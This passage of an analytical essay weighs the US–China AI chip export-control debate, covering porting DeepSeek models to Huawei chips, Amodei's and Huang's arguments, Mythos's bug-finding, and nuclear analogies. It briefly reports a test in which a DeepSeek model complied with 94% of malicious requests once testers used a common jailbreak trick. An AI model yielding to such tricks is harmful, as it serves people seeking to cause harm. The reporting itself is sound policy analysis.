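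Patel also brought up phones and cars. Apple sold iPhones in China for years, and Tesla sold electric cars there. Neither gained lasting control of the market, and Chinese makers of both products now dominate. Huang answered that a driver can change brands overnight, while changing computing platforms takes an enormous amount of time. This is a good reply for cars, but phones are more complicated because they too depend on outside developers. Most Chinese phone makers built their businesses on Android, Google's operating system. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and Google had to stop supplying Huawei with its apps and services. Huawei released its own system, HarmonyOS, that year and has since dropped support for Android apps in newer versions. Patel was right that Apple's presence did not stop Chinese rivals from making phones. But Huang could have replied, and did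 not, that it took an American cut-off to push one of them off American software.

He used telephone networks instead, saying that policies like the ones Patel was defending had pushed the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world, until the country no longer controlled its own networks. He named no particular policy. The United States no longer has a large maker of mobile network equipment, but export bans did not drive the companies out of the business. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, some years after the crash in telecoms spending, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. The history shows that a country can lose an industry and find it very hard to rebuild, but it is weak evidence that export controls cause such losses.

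### What it takes to move a model from CUDA to Huawei

A developer normally writes a model in PyTorch, a free toolkit that supports many kinds of chip. PyTorch breaks the model down into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and passes each one to a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. Nvidia provides kernels for its chips through CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A model's weights are only numbers, so they can be moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's without trouble, but the kernels have to be replaced. Huawei supplies ready-made kernels for common operations, but somebody has to write the rest and adapt the code that divides a large model among many chips.

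DeepSeek's recent models are hard to move to other chips because they save computation in unusual ways. Each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, a design called mixture of experts, and the model uses only selected parts of the earlier text. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the design would have produced hundreds of small operations in ordinary PyTorch, most of which DeepSeek's engineers replaced with larger custom kernels.

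DeepSeek's shift towards Huawei's chips has been slow. Chinese regulators encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Ascend but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It made progress on running finished models, which is easier than training them. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp with support for Ascend from the first day, as Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported. V4 followed in April 2026, reportedly months late because DeepSeek had been rewriting code with Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon. Within hours, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend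 SuperNode systems was "fully adapted" to run V4, the South China Morning Post reported.

Running models on Huawei's chips can be difficult for customers without help from Huawei's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes getting the smaller version of V4 to run on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips for two jobs, grading the answers of twenty other models and answering questions about images. It took twelve patches to Huawei's version of the serving software. Some of the faults caused crashes. Another silently corrupted the output because the software merged several streams of data whenever the model passed from one group of chips to the next, when the streams should have stayed separate.

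Even once the service was running, the chips sometimes stopped under heavy load with errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at once, and its total output fell at six. Yu also switched off several features meant to speed it up, because they gave wrong results or made it unstable.

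Both jobs eventually worked, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores. Yu concluded that the engineering effort cost more than the hardware. The study covers only one machine and one line of software, and its tasks strained the software's least tested parts. Yu expects Huawei to fix several of the defects. The study also lacks a controlled speed comparison with Nvidia's chips. It is still the most detailed public account of what Huang means when he says that such a change takes a lot of work.

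Training shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. With the published recipe, the chips did useful work at 11.67% of their theoretical speed. The team changed how the model was divided among the chips and rewrote the slowest kernels, which raised the figure to 34.22%, almost three times as high. Much of the waste had come from DeepSeek's method of looking back selectively at earlier text, which left the chips' arithmetic units mostly idle while they waited for small, scattered pieces of data.

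This was further training of a finished model, which is a much smaller job than training one from scratch. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at running models but still struggling to train them. The next test may come soon. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report in November that DeepSeek would use Ascend to train its next generation. This is only a reported plan, and the attempt in 2025 failed.

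Switching takes a lot of work, as Huang says, but it is possible, as Patel says. Much of that work has to be done only once, which matters for Huang's argument. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its main software libraries, including the language it writes its kernels in. Anyone in China who wants to run a similar model on Huawei's chips can now start from that code. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh), predicts that DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027. It calls Huawei's ecosystem mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's twelve patches. Both descriptions are probably accurate, but for different users, since DeepSeek has engineers who can fix what is broken.

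AI is making it easier to move away from CUDA. Dwarkesh Patel argued that models should become very good at writing kernels, because a computer can quickly check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs. Huang agreed that Nvidia already uses a lot of AI for this, and the Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune some of its Ascend kernels. If the trend continues, Chinese companies will find it easier to leave CUDA. They will also find it easier to return, which weakens the claim that a lost market cannot be won back.

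### Would Chinese models carry Huawei's chips abroad?

Huang told Patel on 15 April 2026 that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. DeepSeek released V4 later that month. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) called it a departure from Chinese developers' long and almost exclusive reliance on CUDA. *Part 2*, an essay in the newsletter AI Proem, argues that V4 is the kind of event Huang had warned about. It says that Huawei still trails Nvidia in both chips and software, but that the danger lies in a cycle that has now begun, in which DeepSeek improves its models for Ascend, Huawei learns from a demanding customer, and more developers work with CANN.

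The details of the release are less alarming for Nvidia. DeepSeek had tested V4's method of dividing work among chips on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware, and the fast version it published at the time was for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so V4 was not limited to running well on Huawei's chips. But SemiAnalysis found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running models, did not work well with V4, whereas Huawei had demonstrated support from the first day. SemiAnalysis wrote a repair for part of Nvidia's code, and Nvidia adopted it. The episode suggests that when a popular model has poor support for Nvidia's chips, many people have a reason to fix it.

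They can do so because the models are open. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which engineers wrote custom kernels to run the smaller V4 model on four AMD MI250 accelerators, which date from 2021. With 64 simultaneous users, the machine produced about 1,300 tokens (word fragments) a second. If a model can run on hardware that old, a buyer in Kenya or Indonesia is unlikely to need Huawei's chips to use DeepSeek. The buyer may still prefer them if they are cheaper or work immediately, and Huang is concerned about what works "out of the box" for customers without kernel engineers.

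Patel also objected that Huawei has to compete with Nvidia's current products to win customers abroad. Chinese factories, which have no EUV machines, are at about the seven-nanometre generation, while Nvidia will move to 1.6 nanometres within a few years. Patel asked whether any amount of tuning could make up for that. Huang said that the manufacturing process matters less than people think. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips deliver 50 times the performance of the previous generation, Hopper, although the transistors improved by only about 75%, and that the rest of the gain came from design and software.

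His figures show that a company can gain a great deal without better factories. But those gains are Nvidia's, and Huawei would have to match them and then find more to offset its disadvantage in manufacturing. It would also need enough chips left to export after supplying its customers at home. The claim that Chinese models will spread Huawei's hardware around the world is therefore the weakest of the five premises. It depends on Huawei's output and on DeepSeek and its peers no longer supporting Nvidia well, but they still did as of V4.

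### Scarce chips and the research budget

The main argument for the GAIN AI Act is that a chip sold to China is one that an American buyer does without, which follows almost directly when demand for chips exceeds supply. During such a shortage, a sale to China also brings Nvidia little extra revenue, because Nvidia could have sold the same chip, or another made with the same memory and factory time, to somebody else.

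Huang replied that no bottleneck in chipmaking lasts more than two or three years once suppliers believe that the demand is real. He gave the example of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, which was a serious constraint until the industry spent two years expanding it. He thinks even EUV machines will be plentiful in a few years if TSMC is convinced that it needs them. Patel said that other guests had told him the opposite and that he could not judge between them. He also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take 60% of TSMC's three-nanometre production in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If that is right, there will soon be little capacity left to shift from phones and laptops to AI, and further growth will have to come from new factories.

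Huang worries more about electricity. If American data centres run short of power before they run short of chips, selling a chip to China does not deprive an American buyer of one it could have used. This would be a strong reply to supporters of the GAIN AI Act, but power was not yet the tighter limit in April, when Huang was still describing a shortage of processors.

How much lost sales hurt American research depends on the same facts. Huang can cite real losses. When the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off about $5.5 billion because it had built the chips for China and could not easily sell them elsewhere. Huang estimated that the company gave up another $15 billion in sales. He added that the Treasury lost perhaps $3 billion in tax, and that Nvidia lost the profits and scale of such a large market.

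But there is little sign that Nvidia has had to cut back its research. Patel put its revenue at about $60 billion a quarter in 2026. At that rate, the entire Chinese market, as Huang valued it in 2025, would be worth about two and a half months of sales, and Nvidia would not win all of it. Huang said at the end of the interview that Nvidia could afford to develop several different kinds of chip at once, but did not because he had no better idea. If supply catches up with demand around 2028 or 2029, as Huang expects, Nvidia will have chips to spare and losing China will cost it much more. By then, Huawei will have had several more years of Chinese orders.

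## Why do others say that chips should be withheld?

Dario Amodei expects AI to do the work of a nation of experts within a few years, and he wants a democracy to have it first. His case for withholding chips rests on that forecast. He has developed it in three essays since January 2025, and his company, Anthropic, has added policy papers. The argument makes five claims:

1. AI will soon decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
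2. A country's compute limits how capable its best models are and how many copies of them it can run.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips.
4. A lead in AI, even a short one, buys time to prepare defences and to build the next models carefully.
5. Chips sold to China now shorten that lead.

Jensen Huang agrees that the United States should stay ahead, but he disputes most of the rest of the case for withholding chips, especially the idea that a chip shortage is what holds China back.

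### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) defines the AI he has in mind as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could use the training chips to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

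In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines how a government might use 100 million of these geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and so on. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

Dario Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse, but AI could remove that limit. He doubts that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that fell behind in AI, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches.

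ChinaTalk favours the controls but is more cautious about the military effects. It notes that AI has already helped American forces with targeting and logistics in the air campaign over Iran, but argues that wars still consume huge numbers of weapons that have to be built, and that no future version of Anthropic's Mythos model could keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Amodei's definition allows for this, since he says that the physical world may limit how fast the geniuses can work.

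If factories still matter, Amodei's forecast of sudden dominance is weaker, but he has another reason to fear China matching the United States in AI. He argued in 2025 that China could direct more talent and money to military uses than America would, and that its large industrial base would then help it take a commanding lead.

### How much a shortage of compute costs

Amodei helped document the scaling laws, the finding that a model's results improve steadily as its developer trains it with more compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he illustrates them with round numbers. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

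Better methods lower the cost of training a model to a given level of capability, and Amodei guessed that they were cutting it to about a quarter each year. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in response to the cheap, strong models that DeepSeek released that winter. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was roughly on the existing trend. He argued that developers put the savings into training stronger models, so efficient methods do not reduce their demand for chips.

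His fourfold guess makes it possible to estimate what a shortage of compute costs. Suppose that two countries use the same methods, but one has R times as much compute as the other. The weaker country can match the stronger one's best model only after better methods have cut the cost of training it by a factor of R:

delay in years = log R ÷ log 4.

The delay is roughly 20 months with a tenth of the compute, 14 months with a fifth, and six months with half. It would be shorter if the weaker country were adding chips quickly or copying the other's models, and longer if it did not learn of the better methods. Patel told Huang that, by some estimates, China has a tenth of America's compute. That would mean a delay of about 20 months, which is within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives as the company's hope if Washington closes the gaps in its controls.

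The number of copies of a model that a country can run depends more directly on compute, since twice the chips can run twice as many copies. By the formula above, a country that adds 10% to its compute catches up by only about 25 days, but it can also run 10% more copies immediately. Patel stressed this second effect, saying that a million AI hackers are far more dangerous than a thousand, even if they are all the same model.

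### Has China already passed the threshold?

Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, of a type abundant in China. In his view, China has had enough capacity for some time to pose the danger Patel described. He said it can make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them, because it has spare electricity and empty data centres. He added that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms, and that China has a large share of the people who invent them.

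Patel said he was not assuming a threshold amount of compute, because any additional compute helps train a better model or run more copies. Huang asked him to admit in return that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. Both statements are true, but they don't show how much each extra chip is worth to either side.

Huang may be right about the final training run, but a country with enough chips to repeat the training of Mythos might still have too few to work out how to do it. Amodei wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek and its American rivals all own many more chips than they used to train their best-known models. They need the rest for experiments, and sometimes for large models that take more than one attempt. Developing better algorithms also requires chips, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Anthropic argues that more compute leads to more algorithmic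 discoveries, so good algorithms cannot fully replace compute.

Huang's reply does show that the controls can only delay China. Patel accepted this, saying Chinese developers could eventually train a model like Mythos with the chips they had.

Even a delay is possible only if China cannot get the chips elsewhere. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, whereas Huang says China has plenty of chips and can make more. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and jointly deny them to adversaries, since a control has little effect if one supplier ignores it.

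### Mythos and the order of arrival

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

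Anthropic held the model back from the public but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, Nvidia among them, so they could find and repair the flaws first.

Patel argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have had the list of flaws while American companies knew nothing about them. Whether such a model protects or endangers a country depends on how early the country gets it. Huang proposed to prevent a Chinese lead by having American developers race ahead with the large amount of compute they already have.

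The defenders used their head start well. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in the whole of 2025. On 22 May, in a second post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. People could no longer check, report and repair flaws as fast as they were found. In early June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

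That same month, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2. Security researchers found that it matched Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding but trailed American models in other areas, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Defenders had a head start of two or three months in the kinds of bug-finding where GLM-5.2 matched Mythos.

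They have slightly longer by a broader measure. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model in October that performs about as well as one Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, after which criminals and other governments could use the model too, and nobody could recall it.

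Anthropic itself wrote in April that defending the world's software might take years. A few months is enough to repair many of the worst flaws in widely used programs, but not everything, and a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it. ChinaTalk adds that a first-mover advantage in software never lasts long because the other side adapts, for instance by disconnecting its most important networks from the internet. This makes a lead less useful for attacking a rival, though early warning remains just as useful to defenders.

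The example is weaker evidence for the export controls themselves. It shows that coming first was valuable, but the United States might have come first without the controls. Patel said only that compute was one of the reasons it came first. American developers also had more money and more experience with the strongest models, and nobody can test whether the order would have been different in 2026 if China had had more Nvidia chips.

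### Would talking work better?

Huang proposes dialogue instead. He told Patel that treating China as an enemy was unlikely to make the world safer. He said that American and Chinese AI researchers should be talking to each other and that the two sides should try to agree on what not to use AI for. He called this kind of contact "glaringly missing".

ChinaTalk calls the proposal "willfully naïve". It points out that Chinese hackers have broken into American power grids, water utilities and ports, and says that a truce on hacking that Barack Obama sought with Xi Jinping lasted "maybe three months". That last judgement is too harsh. The agreement the two presidents announced in September 2015 covered only the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American firms over the next year, and the agreement may have helped, although the decline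 had begun before it. The agreement did not last, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

A promise about AI would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and could count the chips in a data centre. But a model searching for flaws to repair does much the same work as one searching for flaws to exploit, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart. Amodei sees no way to enforce an agreement to stop building powerful AI, and so no way to persuade authoritarian governments to accept one. Relying on researchers is also a problem because the people at DeepSeek or Moonshot who would attend such meetings do not decide what China's intelligence services do with AI.

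Dialogue can still help where both governments want the same thing and neither gains by cheating. For example, neither wants terrorists to make biological weapons with a Chinese or American model, and researchers could share ways to prevent this without inspecting each other's data centres.

Like Huang, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but unlike him, it argues that they will go best when the United States has a large lead. Cold War history only partly supports this. Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades and still negotiated arms treaties with it, so controls do not rule out agreements. But the first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is far behind may prefer to catch up before signing an agreement.

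### Do controls make the race more dangerous?

Anthropic argues that a close race makes everybody less careful. Companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei describes a lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully.

The opposite view is that holding China back makes both sides more reckless. A government that thinks a rival is trying to keep it weak has reason to hurry and little reason to share what it learns about dangerous models. American developers then know less about how close their rivals are, so they have reason to hurry too.

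Chinese officials see the American lead as a threat. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Amodei's essays are unlikely to reassure him, because in them Amodei looks forward to a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies, and to a lead that might become permanent.

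Selling chips would not necessarily calm the race. China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 well before the 2022 controls, and H200 sales would not make Mythos any less alarming to Chen. The sales would also narrow the gap between the two countries, and Anthropic considers a close race the most dangerous situation.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings do not show why the developers are less careful. Those who are short of chips may use fewer of them for safety tests, but these labs might have neglected such tests anyway.

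The size of the American lead matters more than either side usually admits. Developers who hold a model back for three months of extra testing use up half of a six-month lead, but only a sixth of an 18-month lead. With a lead as short as the one AISI measured, a company has little time for caution. Controls that anger Beijing but leave the United States only a few months ahead therefore do much of the harm that Huang describes and provide little of the safety that Amodei wants. Anthropic concludes that Washington should tighten the controls, because it thinks Chinese developers have kept close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and unauthorised copying of American models. Someone who doubts that Washington can stop those things could reasonably conclude that the controls do more harm than good.

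### What would the United States do with its lead?

The export controls don't make American companies use the extra time for safety. Anthropic's nearest competitors are also American. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both made exceptionally large advances in hacking in the spring of 2026. A longer lead over China would not ease the competition between those two companies.

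Amodei's answer is regulation that would have independent testers examine the strongest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. His argument for chip controls thus also depends on regulation. Anthropic held Mythos back without such a law, but a less cautious company, or Anthropic itself under more pressure, might not.

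Another concern is who would control such powerful AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's 2025 essay as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. Someone who trusts neither would not be much reassured by an American lead. Amodei himself lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power, and he wants democracies to rule out using it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

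He also says that he wants to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot block one without the other, because the same processor can help to design a missile or a drug. China would have to get the medical benefits some other way, for example by buying the drugs.

### Why the argument depends on dates

Withholding chips will work as Amodei intends only if powerful AI arrives before China can make enough chips of its own. In January 2025, he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and that it would take millions of chips. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic expected such systems to have arrived by 2028. Semafor reported that Amodei said at Davos that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips. If he is right about both the timing and the lead, China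 will be short of chips in the years when they matter most.

Amodei does not think the controls can hold China back for more than a few years. He hopes the lead might last longer than the controls because AI is beginning to help build its own successors. In January 2026 he thought a model might be able to build the next one by itself within one or two years. A country ahead at that point could pull further away, and even a lead of a few months might be decisive. But if its rival can copy each new model cheaply, the lead may never grow.

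If powerful AI instead arrives in the late 2030s, China might well have its own advanced chips by then, and the United States would have given up years of sales and developers for a lead that had already disappeared. Amodei says he would still refuse to sell. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever happens, so American chips would not make it dependent and would only strengthen its AI companies in the meantime. This argument can hold even if powerful AI is not coming soon, but only if Huang is wrong about how hard it is for users to leave a computing platform. A temporary boost to Chinese AI companies would also matter less without a critical period.

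Patel told Huang that the next few years were critical because models would soon be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Huang replied that, in that case, the United States should make sure that the world's AI models run on American technology during those years. Patel asked how this would stop a Chinese developer from launching an attack. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. An attack does the same damage whichever company made the chips. Huang hopes to gain the loyalty of Chinese developers, but the benefits of that loyalty would take much longer than a few years to appear.

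## Are advanced chips like nuclear materials?

Advocates of chip controls have compared AI chips both to nuclear weapons and to enriched uranium, and Jensen Huang rejects both comparisons. The two comparisons lead to different policies. No government openly sells nuclear weapons, but several countries export enriched uranium every year for nuclear power stations, under rules about its purity, quantity and use.

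### Bombs or uranium?

At Davos, Dario Amodei compared H200 sales to China with arming North Korea and then "bragging that Boeing made the casings", as TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* reported. He was mocking people who count it as an American win when Chinese AI runs on American hardware. His point was that if a product is dangerous enough, it is no comfort that an American company made it.

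The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats an American label as a benefit in itself, but it doesn't show that chips are as dangerous as nuclear materials. To argue that they are, Amodei relied on his forecast of a country of geniuses and called AI models "essentially cognition". The comparison will seem reasonable to people who share that forecast and absurd to others, so it probably changes few minds. It also leaves out what the United States loses by refusing to sell. The country gives up no market by declining to arm North Korea, but Huang's whole case is about what it gives up in China.

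In the April interview, Patel repeated Amodei's line and then offered a milder one. He said AI is like enriched uranium because it has good and bad uses, and "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Huang started to ask who was sending any. Russia, France and the British-Dutch-German company Urenco all export enriched uranium as reactor fuel. Patel's statement is true only of highly enriched uranium, so the comparison depends on what nuclear rules allow as well as what they forbid.

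### How nuclear controls work

Only one kind of uranium atom, uranium-235, readily sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.72% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, explains in *What is Uranium?* (2023) how enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms towards the wall. It then spins the lighter gas from the middle again.

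Most commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and above 90% it is weapons-grade, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026).

The step from 20% to 90% enrichment takes the least work, even though it is the largest increase in percentage. Natural uranium has about 138 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5% enrichment and four at 20%. At 90%, there is one other atom for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that has reached 20% has therefore removed 134 of the 138 unwanted atoms, or 97%. This is why inspectors worry about stocks of 20% uranium long before anyone has enough 90% uranium for a bomb.

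Quantity matters as well as purity. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that these are not minimum amounts for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker. The IAEA figures determine how often inspectors have to visit. Halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the inspections, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money.

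In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. It can do so only if the government lets inspectors in. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the agency reminded Iran that July that a check of its uranium stock was overdue, and it was still pressing for access in February 2026 (IAEA 2026).

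Countries accept these inspections as part of a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow the IAEA to verify this. In return, Article IV gives them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy (reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010). The main exporters coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines include inspections in the buyer's country and special arrangements for exporting enrichment plants, according to the IAEA's glossary.

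The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, where inspectors check only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The most thorough nuclear inspections therefore take place in countries that have promised not to build a bomb, so they offer little precedent for inspecting China.

### Why governments can control compute

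*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, compares chips with uranium. It starts from what a developer needs to build a model: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once published. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

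Compute is easier to control because it is physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so large projects are hard to hide. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide in 2023 were as large as the one in Iowa where Microsoft's chips helped train GPT-4. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make advanced chips, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

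Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges, data centres as the enrichment plants, and finished models as the enriched uranium. The comparison matters because nuclear exporters sell reactor fuel fairly readily but are very reluctant to sell centrifuges, since a buyer who owns enough of them can make either fuel or a bomb.

If chips are like centrifuges, the nuclear comparison supports the case for controls more than Patel's version did. The equivalent of selling fuel would be letting Chinese customers use American models, or rent time on chips in supervised data centres abroad, without owning the hardware. The US government moved away from that approach when it restricted remote access in November 2026.

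| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dual use | Fuel and weapons; the enrichment level gives a strong clue to the purpose | Medicine, business, hacking and weapons design, all on the same chip |
| Concentration of supply | More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes most of them, and only ASML makes EUV machines |
| Ease of detection | Gives off radiation that instruments can pick up | No radiation; single chips are easy to hide, large data centres are not |
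| Known dangerous quantity | 25 kg of uranium-235, if highly enriched | None |
| Substitutes | Plutonium | Larger numbers of slower chips, better algorithms, copied models |
| Ageing | Keeps for many years | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| Use at a distance | Impossible | Easy, over a network |
| Treaty with inspectors | Yes, since 1970 | No; each country sets its own export controls |

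Some of these differences support the case for controls. Chips age quickly, so refusing to sell them soon has an effect, and a country cannot stockpile them for 20 years as it could uranium. But ageing also means that a sale does less lasting harm, since an H200 sold in 2026 will matter much less in 2032, while weapons-grade uranium will be as dangerous then as it is now.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that chips have no threshold quantity that counts as dangerous. BIS measures chips by total processing performance, which, like an enrichment level, describes the quality of each item but not the amount. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, whereas no amount of reactor fuel will explode like a bomb unless someone enriches it further. The AI Diffusion Rule, since repealed, did limit quantity.

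It would be hard to find a scientific basis for limiting exports to a particular number of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the amount of compute behind a model to the amount of nuclear material in a bomb. It cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. But a bomb needs a critical mass, below which there is no nuclear explosion. More compute improves models gradually, so an official deciding how many H200 chips to license has no similar threshold to work from.

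Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that model weights have no nuclear equivalent. Knowing how to design a bomb is often not enough to build one, because the materials are hard to make. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot AI did in November, someone with moderate skill can run the model without the chips that trained it. Controls on chips can delay such a release and limit how many copies a user can run, but they cannot undo it.

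### Huang's objections

Huang called Amodei's comparison "lunacy" and Patel's "lousy" and "illogical". Patel asked him how compute was not a weapon if it could run a model that finds unknown flaws in all American software. Huang gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

Huang told Patel that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory and even electricity, since all of them help run dangerous models, yet nobody proposes treating a power cable as a weapon. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. It also restricts high-bandwidth memory. Huang answered that American companies still sell plenty of ordinary memory and processors to China, and that he thinks they should.

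Both men described the same policy accurately. It restricts the fastest memory but not ordinary memory, so officials can follow Patel's logic without applying it to everything. Nuclear rules draw similar lines. The full inspection procedures do not apply to uranium still in a mine, and a country can request an exemption for tiny amounts of nuclear material in measuring instruments. Electricity is also a poor example because China generates its own, so the United States cannot withhold it.

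Huang told students at Stanford that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family, his children and people he loves, but recommends atomic bombs to nobody. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that people who start from the comparison "can't finish the rest of the thoughts".

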